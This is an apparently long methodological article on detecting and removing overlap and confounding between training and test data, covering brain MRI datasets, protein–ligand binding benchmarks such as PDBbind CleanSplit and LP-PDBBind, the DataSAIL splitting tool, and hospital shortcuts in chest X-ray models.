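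The control also showed that a high correlation alone is weak evidence of a duplicate. The median correlation between a test image and its closest training image was 0.919 in Nickparvar and 0.900 in the X-rays. Unlike the X-rays, Nickparvar had a second cluster of images with correlations close to 1.

Perceptual hashes can still be useful as a first pass. Asare used one to find 8,922 candidate pairs in a later release of Nickparvar, then kept the 5,786 with a pixel correlation of at least 0.95. By this standard, 35.6% of test images had a near-duplicate in training. The figure is higher than 28.8%, but the release and the threshold were both different. When Asare tried to group duplicates without the correlation check, false matches linked 1,500 training images into one group, because if A matches B and B matches C, all three are grouped together.

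Checking pairs by eye on both sides of the threshold reveals both false matches and missed duplicates. Kirchhoff and colleagues checked 5,000 pairs this way, each made up of a scan and its closest candidate. Of the 1,000 pairs that their hash had flagged, 989 were duplicates. They also found 974 duplicates among the 4,000 pairs it had not flagged, and many of these were different reconstructions or contrast phases of the same scan. Their threshold produced few false matches but missed many duplicates, which is why they call their total a lower bound.

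### Similarity measures for different data

Every similarity measure ignores some differences and exaggerates others.

| Data | Common measure | What it can miss | What it can match wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Perceptual hash, then pixel correlation | Flipped, rotated or cropped copies | Different images with the same layout |
| Text | Share of short character or word sequences in common | Paraphrases and translations | Different texts written from one template |
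| Molecules | Tanimoto similarity of fingerprints | Some molecules that differ by a few bonds | Different molecules built from the same fragments |
| Biological sequences | Percentage identity after alignment | Distant relatives | Unrelated sequences with one short stretch in common |

*MONET* (2026) reports that a perceptual hash sometimes grouped unrelated photographs of small objects on plain backgrounds, even when their codes differed by only one bit. *MONET* therefore added a second pass with a neural network that represents each image as a list of numbers. This pass could also catch copies that had been flipped, heavily cropped or watermarked.

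For text, a common method is to break each test item into overlapping sequences of 13 characters and look for them in the training documents. *Entropy-Guided Dynamic Tokens for Graph-LLM Alignment in Molecular Understanding* (2026) scores each test item by its highest overlap with any training document. A text of 100 characters contains 88 such sequences. Changing one character in the middle breaks 13 of them and leaves 85% intact, so the copy is still easy to find. But changing every thirteenth character, seven in all, reduces the overlap to zero. A paraphrase can do the same. This matters for classifiers that screen prompts, since a reworded request may appear in both datasets undetected.

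Templates cause the opposite problem, because two scanned forms can have the same layout and printed text but different answers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, counts such pairs as near-duplicates and warns that image hashing alone would substantially undercount the collection's duplicates. The audit compares recognised text as well as visual features.

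Chemists often compare molecules using ECFP4 fingerprints, which record the small fragments around each atom as a list of bits. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of bits set in both fingerprints divided by the number set in either. Blake, Deane and Imrie (2026), in *On the limitations of molecular representations*, calculated fingerprints for 10.3 billion purchasable molecules. Even when the fingerprints included stereochemistry, 225 million molecules had the same ECFP4 fingerprint as a structurally different molecule, often because lengthening a carbon chain adds no new kind of fragment. But some nearly identical molecules had a Tanimoto similarity below 0.4, including one pair at 0.276.

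The right threshold is therefore uncertain. *Closed-loop Auto Research for Molecular Property Prediction* filters out molecules with a similarity of 0.9 or more to a test molecule, whereas Huang and colleagues counted pairs from 0.6 up. Blake and colleagues found close analogues in separate clusters even at a threshold of 0.4. A developer could report the overlap at several thresholds, then recheck the closest pairs with another measure. In the Blake study, a fingerprint based on pairs of atoms agreed with a direct comparison of molecular structure better than ECFP4 did.

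For proteins and DNA, developers should set a minimum length for the matching region as well as a minimum percentage identity, because two sequences of 500 letters might match perfectly over 30 letters and have nothing else in common. A simple identity threshold can also miss related proteins that have a common ancestor and similar structures but whose sequences have diverged too far.

### Tracing images to patients

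Different slices of one brain are not duplicates, so Vangala and colleagues needed another way to find shared patients. The Nickparvar files have no patient numbers, but the original figshare scans do. The researchers matched images to their figshare originals, using the same correlation threshold, and copied the numbers across. They traced 201 of the 1,600 test images this way. Of these, 192 (95.5%) came from a patient with another slice in the training set. The same was true of all 28 traceable test images in SARTAJ. Such overlap was almost inevitable because the 3,064 figshare slices came from only 233 patients.

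The rate for Nickparvar's whole test set is unknown, because the traceable images make up 12.6% of it and the other sources supply no patient numbers. Asare traced 305 test images in the later release and found a similar rate, 97.0%.

A matching error could easily have led to the opposite conclusion, that the datasets share no patients. The figshare files store each image column by column, and a program that reads them row by row finds no matches. Developers can guard against this by adding a few known copies to the data and confirming that the search finds them. Vangala and colleagues could also check for false matches, because Nickparvar's "no tumour" images did not come from figshare, and none of them matched.

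Patient numbers can be unreliable as well. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, noticed that some patient numbers in the figshare dataset differed only in their final letters. If those letters do not distinguish patients, the 233 numbers represent 209 people. The dataset's creator advised treating each number as a separate person, but nobody could check this against the original records. When such evidence is missing, developers can follow *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* and mark the overlap as "unknown" instead of assuming there is none.

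The audit must cover the data that the developers actually used for training. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) found no patients shared between the training and test sets of WSI-VQA, a benchmark built from microscope slides. But the training set of another benchmark, WSI-Bench, contained every patient in WSI-VQA's test set. A model trained on WSI-Bench and tested on WSI-VQA would therefore be tested only on patients from its training data.

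### The score barely changed

Vangala and colleagues expected the duplicates to have inflated the scores. They trained nine networks on Nickparvar's training images, using three random seeds for each, and scored them on the test set with and without the 460 duplicates. They measured balanced accuracy, the share of images classified correctly in each class, averaged over the classes. Removing the duplicates instead raised the score by 0.009 on average. For the six networks that scored above 0.9, the score changed by no more than 0.003.

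If this were plain accuracy, the networks would have done about three percentage points worse on the duplicates than on the other images (0.009 divided by 0.288). The group offers three possible explanations:

- The duplicated images may be no easier than the rest, and perhaps harder, since the weakest networks improved most when they were removed.
- Twelve passes through the training data, with random cropping and other alterations, may not have been enough for the networks to memorise individual images.
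- The task may be so easy with the help of shortcuts that memorising images adds nothing.

To test the first explanation, they used two general models that had not been trained on these collections. The comparison was inconclusive because one model did better on the duplicates than on the other images, by 0.035, and the other did worse, by 0.101. They also measured how much each part of an image influenced the predictions. About 29% of the influence came from outside the brain for duplicates and 28% for other images, which they take as further evidence against memorisation. That evidence is weak because Ghosh and colleagues found that heatmaps looked alike for models with and without leakage.

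The result also does not measure the effect of shared patients. When Asare removed both kinds of overlap, 773 of the 1,600 test images remained and accuracy fell by 3.5 to 4.2 points. However, this also removed nearly all the images traced to figshare, on which the networks had scored at least 98%, so accuracy may have fallen partly because the remaining mixture of images was harder.

Li and Oluwadare avoided this problem by working with the original figshare scans, which contained no identical images. They trained four networks with the data split by patient and again with it split by slice, and scored all 3,064 slices both ways. Balanced accuracy was 3.2 to 4.6 points higher when they split by slice. They could not tell whether the networks were recognising patients or something else the slices had in common, such as the scanner.

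### Predicting tumours from file metadata

Vangala and colleagues also tested how well they could predict the labels without looking at any anatomy. They fitted a set of decision trees to file properties such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings. On the official test set, this model distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959. Of the nine networks, the best scored 0.989 on the same task, and the widely used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 scored 0.965 and 0.967.

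The metadata were informative because the "no tumour" images came from a different source, which is called source-label confounding. The networks received only resized pixels, not the metadata, so the result does not prove that they relied on an image's origin. But image processing can leave traces in the pixels, so a high score on this test set cannot show whether a network learned to recognise tumours or sources.

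The same check gave a different result for the chest X-rays. Metadata predicted the label with a balanced accuracy of 0.992 in cross-validation within the training set, but only 0.496 on the official test set, where guessing gives 0.5. Developers should therefore run a metadata baseline on the same test data as the model. Vangala and colleagues recommend this baseline above their other checks because it takes minutes and would have exposed a problem that removing duplicates did not. *Label leakage through file headers* (2026) applies similar checks to six public mammography datasets, three of which failed at least one check. In one dataset, image dimensions alone gave a score of 0.979.

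### When most of the outside dataset is familiar

The overlap between collections was larger than the overlap within Nickparvar. Of SARTAJ's 3,264 images, 2,705 (82.9%) also appeared in Nickparvar, nearly all as byte-identical copies. This left only 559 images for an external test. The 82.9% is the overlap with all of Nickparvar, so a model that used only its official training set would have trained on somewhat fewer of SARTAJ's images.

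Suppose a model has seen 82.9% of the entries in a supposedly external dataset. It classifies 99% of those correctly, but only 70% of the ones it has not seen. Its score on the whole dataset is

0.829 × 99% + 0.171 × 70% ≈ 94%

The overall score of 94% overstates accuracy on new entries by 24 points. It would also change little if that accuracy fell. A drop from 70% to 50% on new entries would still leave the overall score at about 91%.

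The inflation equals the share of seen entries multiplied by the accuracy gap between seen and unseen entries, so even a large overlap inflates accuracy only slightly if the gap is small. The real gap for SARTAJ seems to have been much smaller than in this example. On the 559 clean images, the nine networks' balanced accuracy averaged 0.030 lower than on Nickparvar's official test set. One network, ResNet-18, improved from 0.862 to 0.924, although the paper's text mentions three networks that improved. Calibration error was also similar, at 0.048 compared with 0.044. These results are uncertain because SARTAJ has known errors in its tumour labels.

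Networks trained on the tiny Navoneel collection transferred less well. Their balanced accuracy for detecting any tumour fell from 0.745 on held-out Navoneel images to 0.565 on the clean SARTAJ images. Vangala and colleagues caution that they used one fixed training schedule and audited one family of datasets, so their rates are not estimates for medical imaging in general.

Duplicate images in BDNeuro-MRI could have hidden much of one network's drop in accuracy. Asare's six networks scored between 94.5% and 95.6% on Nickparvar's test set, but between 77.6% and 95.0% on the 1,675 BDNeuro images that did not duplicate Nickparvar's or each other. The network with the lowest external score had been the best on the validation data. If Asare had kept the duplicates and this network had classified 95% of them correctly, its external score would have been about 90% instead of 77.6%.

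### Fungal barcodes

Overlap can vary just as widely between test sets for a single model. In *BarcodeMamba+*, Gao, Lowe and colleagues (2025) trained a model to identify fungi from DNA barcodes, which are short, standard stretches of DNA. They counted how many of the distinct barcodes and species in three test sets also occurred in the training data. The accuracies below are for the larger version of their model.

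| Test set | Barcodes also in training | Species also in training | Accuracy at naming the species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeasts | 86.7% | 53.2% | 83.6% |
| Filamentous fungi | 6.5% | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| MycoAI benchmark | 100% | 100% | 88.9% |

The preprocessing removed repeated barcode–label pairs before the split, but every barcode in the largest test set also appeared in training. Gao and colleagues conclude that the yeast and MycoAI sets mainly measure performance on familiar sequences, and treat the filamentous fungi as the most rigorous test.

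Accuracy was lowest on the test set that shared the fewest barcodes with the training data, but the overlap may not fully explain the difference, because the test sets also cover different groups of fungi. An identical barcode in the training data also did not guarantee a correct answer. When Gao and colleagues used the label of the best match from BLAST, a program that searches for similar sequences, they got the right species for only 55.0% of the MycoAI set. This may be because only 7% of the training sequences had a species label.

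The 6.5% includes only identical barcodes, so a sequence that differs from a training barcode by one letter counts as new. Gao and colleagues also excluded test sequences from classes absent from the training data. The 50.4% therefore measures how well the model assigns mostly new barcodes to known species, and cannot support a claim about unseen species.

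## Removing overlap without ruining the test

Once an audit has found entries that the training and test data share, developers can separate the two in three ways.

| Method | Cost in data | Cost in relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Delete from the test data | A smaller test set, so a less precise score | The remaining cases may be easier or harder than those in the intended use |
| Delete from the training data | A smaller training set, and the work of refitting the model | The score describes the refitted model, which may not be the one people use |
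| Pool all the data and divide it again | Often a much smaller training set, and some entries that fit on neither side | Nobody can compare the new scores with published ones |

Anyone testing a finished model that they cannot refit has to delete overlapping entries from the test data, which can shrink the test set considerably. In the brain-scan collection SARTAJ, deletion left only 559 of the 3,264 images, which makes the standard error of an accuracy about 2.4 times as large. Developers who can refit the model should count the affected entries in both the training and test data before choosing which to delete from, because a few training entries may resemble a large part of the test set.

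Researchers have to decide how similar two entries must be for one to be removed. To support a claim that a predictor works on new kinds of protein or molecule, removing identical entries is not enough, and the similarity threshold defines what "new" means. A lower threshold removes more data and makes the test less representative of uses in which new cases resemble old ones.

### How CleanSplit filtered PDBbind

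PDBbind is a collection of about 19,000 complexes, each a protein with a small molecule (a ligand) bound to it. It records how tightly each pair binds, and drug researchers train models to predict this. They commonly test the models on CASF-2016, a benchmark of 285 complexes from the same collection. The label is the pK value, the negative base-10 logarithm of a measured binding constant, so a difference of one unit means the constant differs by a factor of ten.

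Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, kept the benchmark intact and deleted from the training data. They called the result PDBbind CleanSplit. They compared every training complex with every test complex in three respects:

- **Protein:** the TM score, which compares the folded shapes of two proteins and reaches 1 when they are identical.
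- **Ligand:** the Tanimoto similarity of the molecules' fingerprints, *T*.
- **Binding pose:** the typical distance *d* between the atoms of the two ligands after a program has overlaid the proteins, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).

The comparison used protein shapes because proteins with different sequences can have similar shapes. One training protein and one test protein shared only 53% of their sequence, but their TM score was 0.93 and their binding pockets were identical. The ligand's pose also matters because the same ligand can bind to two different places on the same protein.

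The filter then took each pair of complexes through four checks:

1. If the pK values differ by more than 1, keep the training complex.
2. Otherwise, if *T* is above 0.9, delete it, whatever the protein.
3. If the TM score is 0.8 or less, keep it.
4. If *T* + (1 − *d*) is above 0.8, delete it.

The last check lets a close match in pose make up for a weaker match between ligands. With *T* = 0.6, the filter deletes the training complex if the ligands lie within 0.8 Å of each other. With *T* = 0.9, the highest value that reaches this check, the limit is 1.1 Å.

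Graber and colleagues found nearly 600 close pairs between training and benchmark complexes, involving 49% of the benchmark's complexes. Removing 711 training complexes, or 4% of the training set, was enough to eliminate these pairs. Deleting the benchmark complexes instead would have removed almost half the benchmark.

They next looked for redundancy within the training data, where nearly half of the complexes had a close relative. A random split would put many of these relatives in different sets, one in training and the other in validation, and inflate the validation score. They linked similar complexes, using stricter criteria for a match, and repeatedly deleted the one with the most links until no links remained. This removed another 1,451 complexes, or 7.8%. Cross-validation scores fell, as expected, but benchmark scores improved despite the smaller training set. Graber and colleagues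 suggest that the models had been overfitting to the clusters of similar complexes.

The first check is meant to preserve "activity cliffs", pairs of similar complexes that bind with very different strength, because a model can learn from them. But it makes the filter depend on the test labels. Suppose a test complex has a pK of 7.2 and three very similar training complexes have values of 7.1, 7.3 and 9.0. The filter deletes the first two and keeps the third. A model that copies values from similar training complexes would have done well before filtering but will now be badly wrong, so the filtered test may exaggerate how poorly copying works on new complexes. The filter also leaves some training complexes that closely resemble test complexes, so developers who want to claim that nothing similar remains should filter on the inputs alone.

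### A lookup table as a baseline

Graber and colleagues tested how well a program could predict labels by copying from the training data, without learning anything. For each test complex, it found the five most similar training complexes and averaged their labels. With the full training data, its predictions had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. After filtering, the correlation was 0.653. A version that compared only the ligands, not the proteins, did almost as well, with a correlation of 0.707 before filtering and 0.625 after.

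They then tried to retrain the leading published models, but most lacked usable training code or relied on data that were not public. They succeeded with Pafnucy, a 2018 model that represents the complex as a three-dimensional grid, and GenScore, which represents it as a graph. They also built their own graph-based model, GEMS, which takes some of its inputs from networks pretrained on protein sequences and molecules. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in pK units, so lower is better.

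| Method | Error, full PDBbind | Error, CleanSplit | Correlation, CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup, similar complexes | 1.517 | 1.648 | 0.653 |
| Lookup, similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 | 0.625 |
| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 | 0.746 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 | 0.803 |

GenScore's performance fell much less than Pafnucy's in relative terms, with an error of 1.362 and a correlation of 0.780 on the filtered CleanSplit data. Pafnucy beat GEMS with the full training data but did worse than both GEMS and GenScore on CleanSplit.

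Two details make the comparison less clear-cut. Pafnucy's error of 1.046 came from retraining it on a newer release of PDBbind. Its original publication reported 1.42, according to a table in *GRIPHIN* (Rose, Seidel and Langer, 2026), so on CleanSplit it did only slightly worse than its published score. GEMS was also tuned in a way that Pafnucy and GenScore were not. Its first version did much worse on CleanSplit than on the full data, and Graber and colleagues reached 1.308 only after substantially changing its design.

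Rose and colleagues trained their own model, GRIPHIN, on CleanSplit without adjusting its settings and obtained a correlation of 0.76. When they removed all information about the protein, the correlation fell to 0.65, the same as the lookup program achieves by averaging five labels. The lookup is therefore worth running on the filtered data too. Without its result, readers might take a correlation of 0.65 as evidence that a model has learned something about binding.

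### Dividing PDBbind again

The earlier *Leak Proof PDBBind* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2023) pooled the data and divided them again. The new split, LP-PDBBind, has 11,513 complexes for training, 2,422 for validation and 4,860 for testing. No training protein has more than 50% sequence similarity to a protein in the other two sets. For ligands the limit is 99%, which excludes little more than identical molecules. Li and colleagues chose this looser limit because similar ligands can interact differently with different proteins, and a model can learn from the contrast.

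They considered splitting by date but found it insufficient. Researchers keep developing new drugs for well-studied proteins and testing old drugs on new ones, so a complex published after the cut-off may contain almost the same protein or ligand as an earlier one. Their own split made the training set much smaller.

Li and colleagues tested four models in their original form and after retraining on LP-PDBBind. One of them, AutoDock Vina, is a physics-inspired formula with six adjustable parameters, while the other three learn far more from data. The group also tested the models on BDB2020+, a set of 115 complexes that they compiled from measurements deposited after 2020 and filtered by the same similarity criteria. Errors are in kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), and 1.36 kcal/mol corresponds to one pK unit.

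| Model | LP-PDBBind test, original | LP-PDBBind test, retrained | BDB2020+, original | BDB2020+, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDock Vina | 2.85 | 2.56 | 3.31 | 2.10 |
| RF-Score | 1.89 | 2.10 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| IGN | 1.82 | 2.16 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| DeepDTA | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.98 | 1.72 |

The original DeepDTA appeared best by a wide margin on the LP-PDBBind test set, but some of the test proteins and ligands had been in its training data. After retraining without this overlap, it came third. It also came third on BDB2020+, both before and after retraining, so the score without overlap was a better guide to its performance on new data.

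All four models did better on BDB2020+ after retraining. The split may not explain all of the improvement, because Li and colleagues also cleaned the data, for example by removing ligands that form permanent chemical bonds with the protein. Retraining seems to have helped most with unfamiliar proteins, though the samples are small. On 23 complexes of EGFR, a cancer-related protein unlike those in the training data, IGN's correlation rose from 0.36 to 0.65. On 40 complexes of a coronavirus protein with a close relative in the training data, it fell from 0.64 to 0.61.

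### Rankings on unseen targets

*Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) used a harder test, evaluating models on a kind of binding pocket absent from training. The study grouped PDBbind complexes by pocket similarity, chose seven groups, and held out each in turn. GEMS had a correlation of 0.815 on CASF-2016 but averaged only 0.470 on the held-out groups. A variant with additional pretrained inputs from a network called ATOMICA was slightly worse on CASF-2016, at 0.808, but better on the held-out groups, at 0.498. GenScore was the best model on two of the groups, but its correlation on another was only 0.047.

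The held-out groups contained between 207 and 2,714 complexes, so holding out the largest removed about 14% of the data. The smaller training sets do not explain the low scores, since models trained on them still did well on CASF-2016. However, part of the drop may come from using correlation as the measure. CASF-2016 covers 57 protein families, and some of a model's correlation can come from differences in how tightly those families tend to bind. Those differences do not help it rank complexes within a single group. Li and colleagues point out a related effect in BDB2020+, whose pK values run from 4 to 10 instead of 0 to 12. A narrower range tends to lower the correlation even when the errors are small.

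The choice of test can also change which inputs seem useful. In *HonestAffinity*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained variants of one model on LP-PDBBind. Adding representations from the pretrained protein network ESM-2 raised the correlation on CASF-2016 from 0.713 to 0.747 but lowered it on the main LP-PDBBind test set from 0.531 to 0.507. Marking which parts of the protein form the pocket also improved results on CASF-2016 but worsened them on LP-PDBBind.

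Wei and colleagues' CASF-2016 scores overstate the benefit of any input that helps a model recognise what it has seen, because 124 of the 285 complexes were in their training data. On the other 161, the advantage from ESM-2 shrank to 0.014. Li and colleagues defined three versions of the LP-PDBBind test set by data quality, with the same similarity limits in each, but Wei and colleagues describe them as increasingly strict about similarity. The harm from ESM-2 grew from one version to the next, but this is not evidence that it grows as the proteins become less familiar.

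Models sometimes keep the same ranking under a strict split. T-Alpha, a complex model that combines several representations of the protein and ligand, scored higher than GRIPHIN on CASF-2016 (0.87 to 0.80) and LP-PDBBind (0.55 to 0.50). Its lead was much larger on BDB2020+ (0.68 to 0.38).

### Two definitions of leakage

LP-PDBBind sets limits on similarity, but developers may also want a single number for how much similarity remains, so that they can compare one split with another. Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025), in *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, discuss two. The first, which they take from earlier work on language processing, is the average similarity of a test entry to its nearest training entry:

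leakage = (1 / number of test entries) × Σ over test entries *x* of [ the largest sim(*x*, *x′*) over all training entries *x′* ]

They consider this incomplete because it counts only the closest match for each test entry and ignores the validation set. Their own definition adds up the similarity of every pair of entries that the split separates. If π is a split that assigns each entry to a fold, such as training, validation or test, then

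L(π) = Σ over pairs *x*, *x′* in different folds of sim(*x*, *x′*) × κ(*x*) × κ(*x′*)

Here κ is 1 for a single entry. If *x* stands for a cluster, κ is the number of entries in it, so similarities between large clusters count for more. To compare datasets of different sizes, Joeres and colleagues divide L(π) by the total similarity of all pairs, which gives a scaled score between 0 and 1.

The two definitions can give conflicting results. Suppose one test entry is identical to one of 1,000 training entries and has no similarity to the rest. Its nearest-neighbour similarity is 1, and it adds 1 to the total. If another test entry has a similarity of 0.1 to all 1,000, its nearest-neighbour similarity is only 0.1, but it adds 100 to the total. A lookup program could exploit the identical entry but would gain little from 1,000 weak similarities. The nearest-neighbour figure is therefore a better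 warning of memorisation, while the total is useful for keeping whole regions of a dataset apart.

The scaled score should also be compared with the score of a random split. A random split into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data separates about 34% of all pairs (1 − 0.8² − 0.1² − 0.1²), so its scaled leakage will be about 0.34 whatever the data. A score of 0.33 therefore means that a split with these proportions is about as good as a random one, not that a third of the information has leaked. Scores for splits with different proportions are not comparable, because the score of a random split depends on the proportions.

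### Why the exact problem is hard

Putting all the data in one fold gives an L(π) of zero, the lowest possible value. Joeres and colleagues proved that minimising L(π) is NP-hard when the folds must have specified sizes. A fast algorithm that solved every case exactly would therefore also provide fast algorithms for a large class of problems widely believed to have none.

Their proof starts from minimum *k*-section, a known NP-hard problem: divide the points of a network into *k* groups of equal size while cutting as few links as possible. In the data-splitting version, each point becomes an entry, two entries have a similarity of 1 if a link joins them and 0 otherwise, and the *k* folds must be exactly equal in size. L(π) is then the number of links cut, so any method that always found the best data split would also solve minimum *k*-section. They extend the proof to data with several types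 of entity, such as drugs and proteins, by copying each point and giving the copies such a high similarity that the best split never separates them.

Their program, DataSAIL, finds a good split instead of the best one:

1. It calculates the similarity of every pair of entries, or accepts similarities from the user.
2. It groups the entries into a fixed number of clusters, 50 in most of the published experiments.
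3. It assigns whole clusters to folds so as to minimise the similarity between folds.
4. It gives every entry the fold of its cluster.

The third step is an integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with whole-number unknowns and only linear formulas. For each cluster and fold, a variable is 1 if the cluster is in that fold and 0 if not. For each pair of clusters A and B, another variable *z* is 1 if they are in different folds. The solver minimises the sum of similarity times *z* over all pairs. Each cluster must belong to exactly one fold, and each fold must reach its requested size, within a tolerance. For every fold, *z* must also be at least A's value for that fold minus B's, which forces *z* to be 1 whenever A is in a fold that B is not. With only 50 clusters, standard solvers can handle this quickly however many entries the dataset has.

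Users can add a rule that preserves the proportion of each label in every fold. This matters when similar entries tend to have the same label, because minimising similarity between folds could otherwise put most of the positive cases in one fold.

When each example is a pair, such as a drug and a protein, DataSAIL can split both types of entity at once. It keeps a pair only if both members end up in the same fold and discards the others, which loses data, as already described for pair-input tests.

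### What DataSAIL achieved

Joeres and colleagues compared DataSAIL with random splits and other splitting tools on datasets of molecular properties and on LP-PDBBind. Performance generally fell more on splits with less leakage. On LP-PDBBind, every model did worst when neither the drugs nor the proteins resembled those in training. For the toxicity dataset Tox21, about 50 clusters gave a good split, and using more than 150 did not improve it. DataSAIL was the slowest of the tools they timed, although another tool did not finish the largest job within 12 hours.

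The *Addendum* of 2026 compares DataSAIL's splits with those each dataset's creators had published. FreeSolv and HIV, both shown in the table, are two of the 14 datasets it takes from MoleculeNet, a collection of molecular benchmarks. PLINDER contains protein–ligand complexes, and PINDER contains pairs of interacting proteins.

| Dataset | Scaled leakage, published split | Scaled leakage, DataSAIL |
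|---|---|---|
| FreeSolv | 0.323 | 0.141 |
| HIV | 0.331 | 0.307 |
| LP-PDBBind | 0.448 | 0.428 |
| PLINDER | 0.068 | 0.025 |
| PINDER | 0.007 | 0.014 |

DataSAIL's splits had less leakage than the published splits on all 14 MoleculeNet datasets. The reduction was more than half for FreeSolv but only 7% for HIV. The published HIV split keeps molecules with the same core structure together, a common precaution among chemists, but by this measure it is no better than a random split. For PINDER, the dataset's own split had about half the leakage of DataSAIL's.

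LP-PDBBind allows no training protein to be more than 50% similar to a test protein. DataSAIL minimises the total similarity between the training and test sets, which does not guarantee a limit for any one pair, so its slightly lower score on LP-PDBBind does not make its split safer. A split with a low total could still leave a few near-identical pairs on opposite sides. Developers who use DataSAIL can check for such pairs by also reporting the highest nearest-neighbour similarity, and can then delete any above their limit.

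### When the test is too strict

A very strict split can test a predictor on cases it will never be used for. A chemist who is improving a drug for a well-known protein will mostly need predictions for molecules that differ slightly from ones already measured. For this chemist, removing every relative of the test proteins from the training data would make the predictor look worse than it is. Joeres and colleagues warn that their own splits give "overly pessimistic results" if future data will resemble the training data.

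Other users do need the strict test. According to *Improving generalisability of 3D binding affinity models in low data regimes* (2024), many proteins in PDBbind have a measurement for only one ligand, and very few have measurements for more than 100. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* gives the example of APOE4, a protein variant that greatly increases the risk of Alzheimer's disease. PDBbind has two complexes of it, with nearly identical ligands. Some cases fall in between, because a laboratory may have a few measurements of its own. In the study, when GEMS was trained further on 25 complexes from each unseen group, its average correlation rose from 0.470 to 0.537. That result supports a claim about proteins with a little data, not about entirely new ones.

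No single threshold suits all these users. Developers can instead calculate the similarity of each test entry to its nearest training entry, group the entries into bands by similarity, and report the score and number of entries for each band. Users can then look at the bands that resemble their own cases.

Graber and colleagues' results can be split into two bands, according to whether a benchmark complex had a close match in PDBbind before filtering. Of the 285 complexes, 144 had none. The paper reports GEMS's error on these 144 and on the whole benchmark, so the error on the other 141 can be estimated by subtracting the summed squared error for the 144 from that for all 285.

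| GEMS trained on | All 285 complexes | 144 with no close match | 141 with a close match in PDBbind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PDBbind | 1.223 | 1.483 | about 0.88 |
| CleanSplit | 1.308 | 1.367 | about 1.24 |

GEMS scored slightly worse overall after filtering. When the results are split into bands, it scored much worse on familiar complexes and better on unfamiliar ones, even though it had less training data.

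Bands can also be used to estimate performance for a different mix of cases. If a share *p* of a user's complexes have a close match, the expected squared error is *p* times the squared error in the familiar band plus (1 − *p*) times that in the unfamiliar band. For these figures, the two versions of GEMS have the same expected error when *p* is about 30%. Above that share, the model trained on all the data, including the complexes that CleanSplit removed, would do better. Developers can therefore filter the training data to evaluate a method, then restore the deleted entries for the model they release, as long as they make clear which model each score describes.

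The 30% is only an illustration, because CleanSplit's definition of a close match includes a similar pK value. A user who wants a prediction does not know the pK value yet, so they cannot tell which band a new complex belongs to. The familiar band also excludes complexes that closely resemble a training complex but bind very differently, so its error is lower than a user would see in practice. Bands for practical use should depend only on the model's inputs.

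Scores may differ between bands for reasons other than similarity. Familiar proteins might be easier to predict because researchers have measured them more accurately, or because their labels cover a narrower range. Comparing two models within the same band, or a model with the lookup program, avoids most of this problem. If a model beats the lookup only where the training data contain close relatives, it offers little to someone working on a new protein. If the bands are narrow, the least familiar one may also have so few entries that its score is too imprecise to be of much use. Developers can merge bands until each has enough entries, or collect more unfamiliar cases.

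## Clues that remain when no entry is shared

Suppose a benchmark takes its X-rays of sick patients from one hospital and its X-rays of healthy people from another. A predictor that recognises the hospital will do well on new patients from the same two hospitals, even if it has learned nothing about the disease. Removing every duplicate and shared patient will not remove this clue, because it comes from how the creators built the benchmark.

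This is source-label confounding, which also allowed file metadata alone to separate tumour from "no tumour" in the brain-scan collections. The construction of a benchmark can give away the labels in several ways:

- The positive and negative entries come from different sources.
- The negatives are artificial. Many databases record only positives, such as drugs known to bind to a protein, so researchers generate negatives by some rule, such as pairing proteins from different parts of the cell, and a model can learn the rule.
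- Each class has its own template, such as a fixed opening sentence that appears only in the positive examples.
- Collection habits tie the format to the label. Staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, so the angle of the image hints at how ill the patient is.

### Recognising the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how much a clue such as the source hospital can contribute to a test score. They trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). No patient appeared in both the training and test sets. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images but only 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking the test images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

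This figure follows from the class counts. Mount Sinai supplied about 91% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the images without pneumonia. If a model ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, a random pneumonia image ranks above a random image without pneumonia in 73% of pairs (0.91 × 0.80) and ties with it in about 25%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86.

A network could identify the hospital in over 99.9% of test images, so a pneumonia model could have used the hospital as a clue. A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on their combined test images, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images and 0.733 on NIH's. Knowing the hospital helps a model rank a Mount Sinai image against an NIH image, but not two images from the same hospital. On images from a third source, in Indiana, the model's AUC was 0.815, but this estimate is imprecise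 because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues then drew training cohorts with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the internal score rose but the score on the Indiana data did not. This experiment is better evidence of a shortcut than the fall from 0.931 to 0.815, because the cohorts were designed to differ only in the link between hospital and label.

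During the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took their positive and negative images from separate collections. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reconstructed such a dataset in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from an NIH collection. Networks trained on it lost half their predictive performance when tested on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

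The group looked for other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop also persisted when they counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so differences in what the labels meant were unlikely to be the cause. They then swapped the small left/right markers between positive and negative images. Adding a marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

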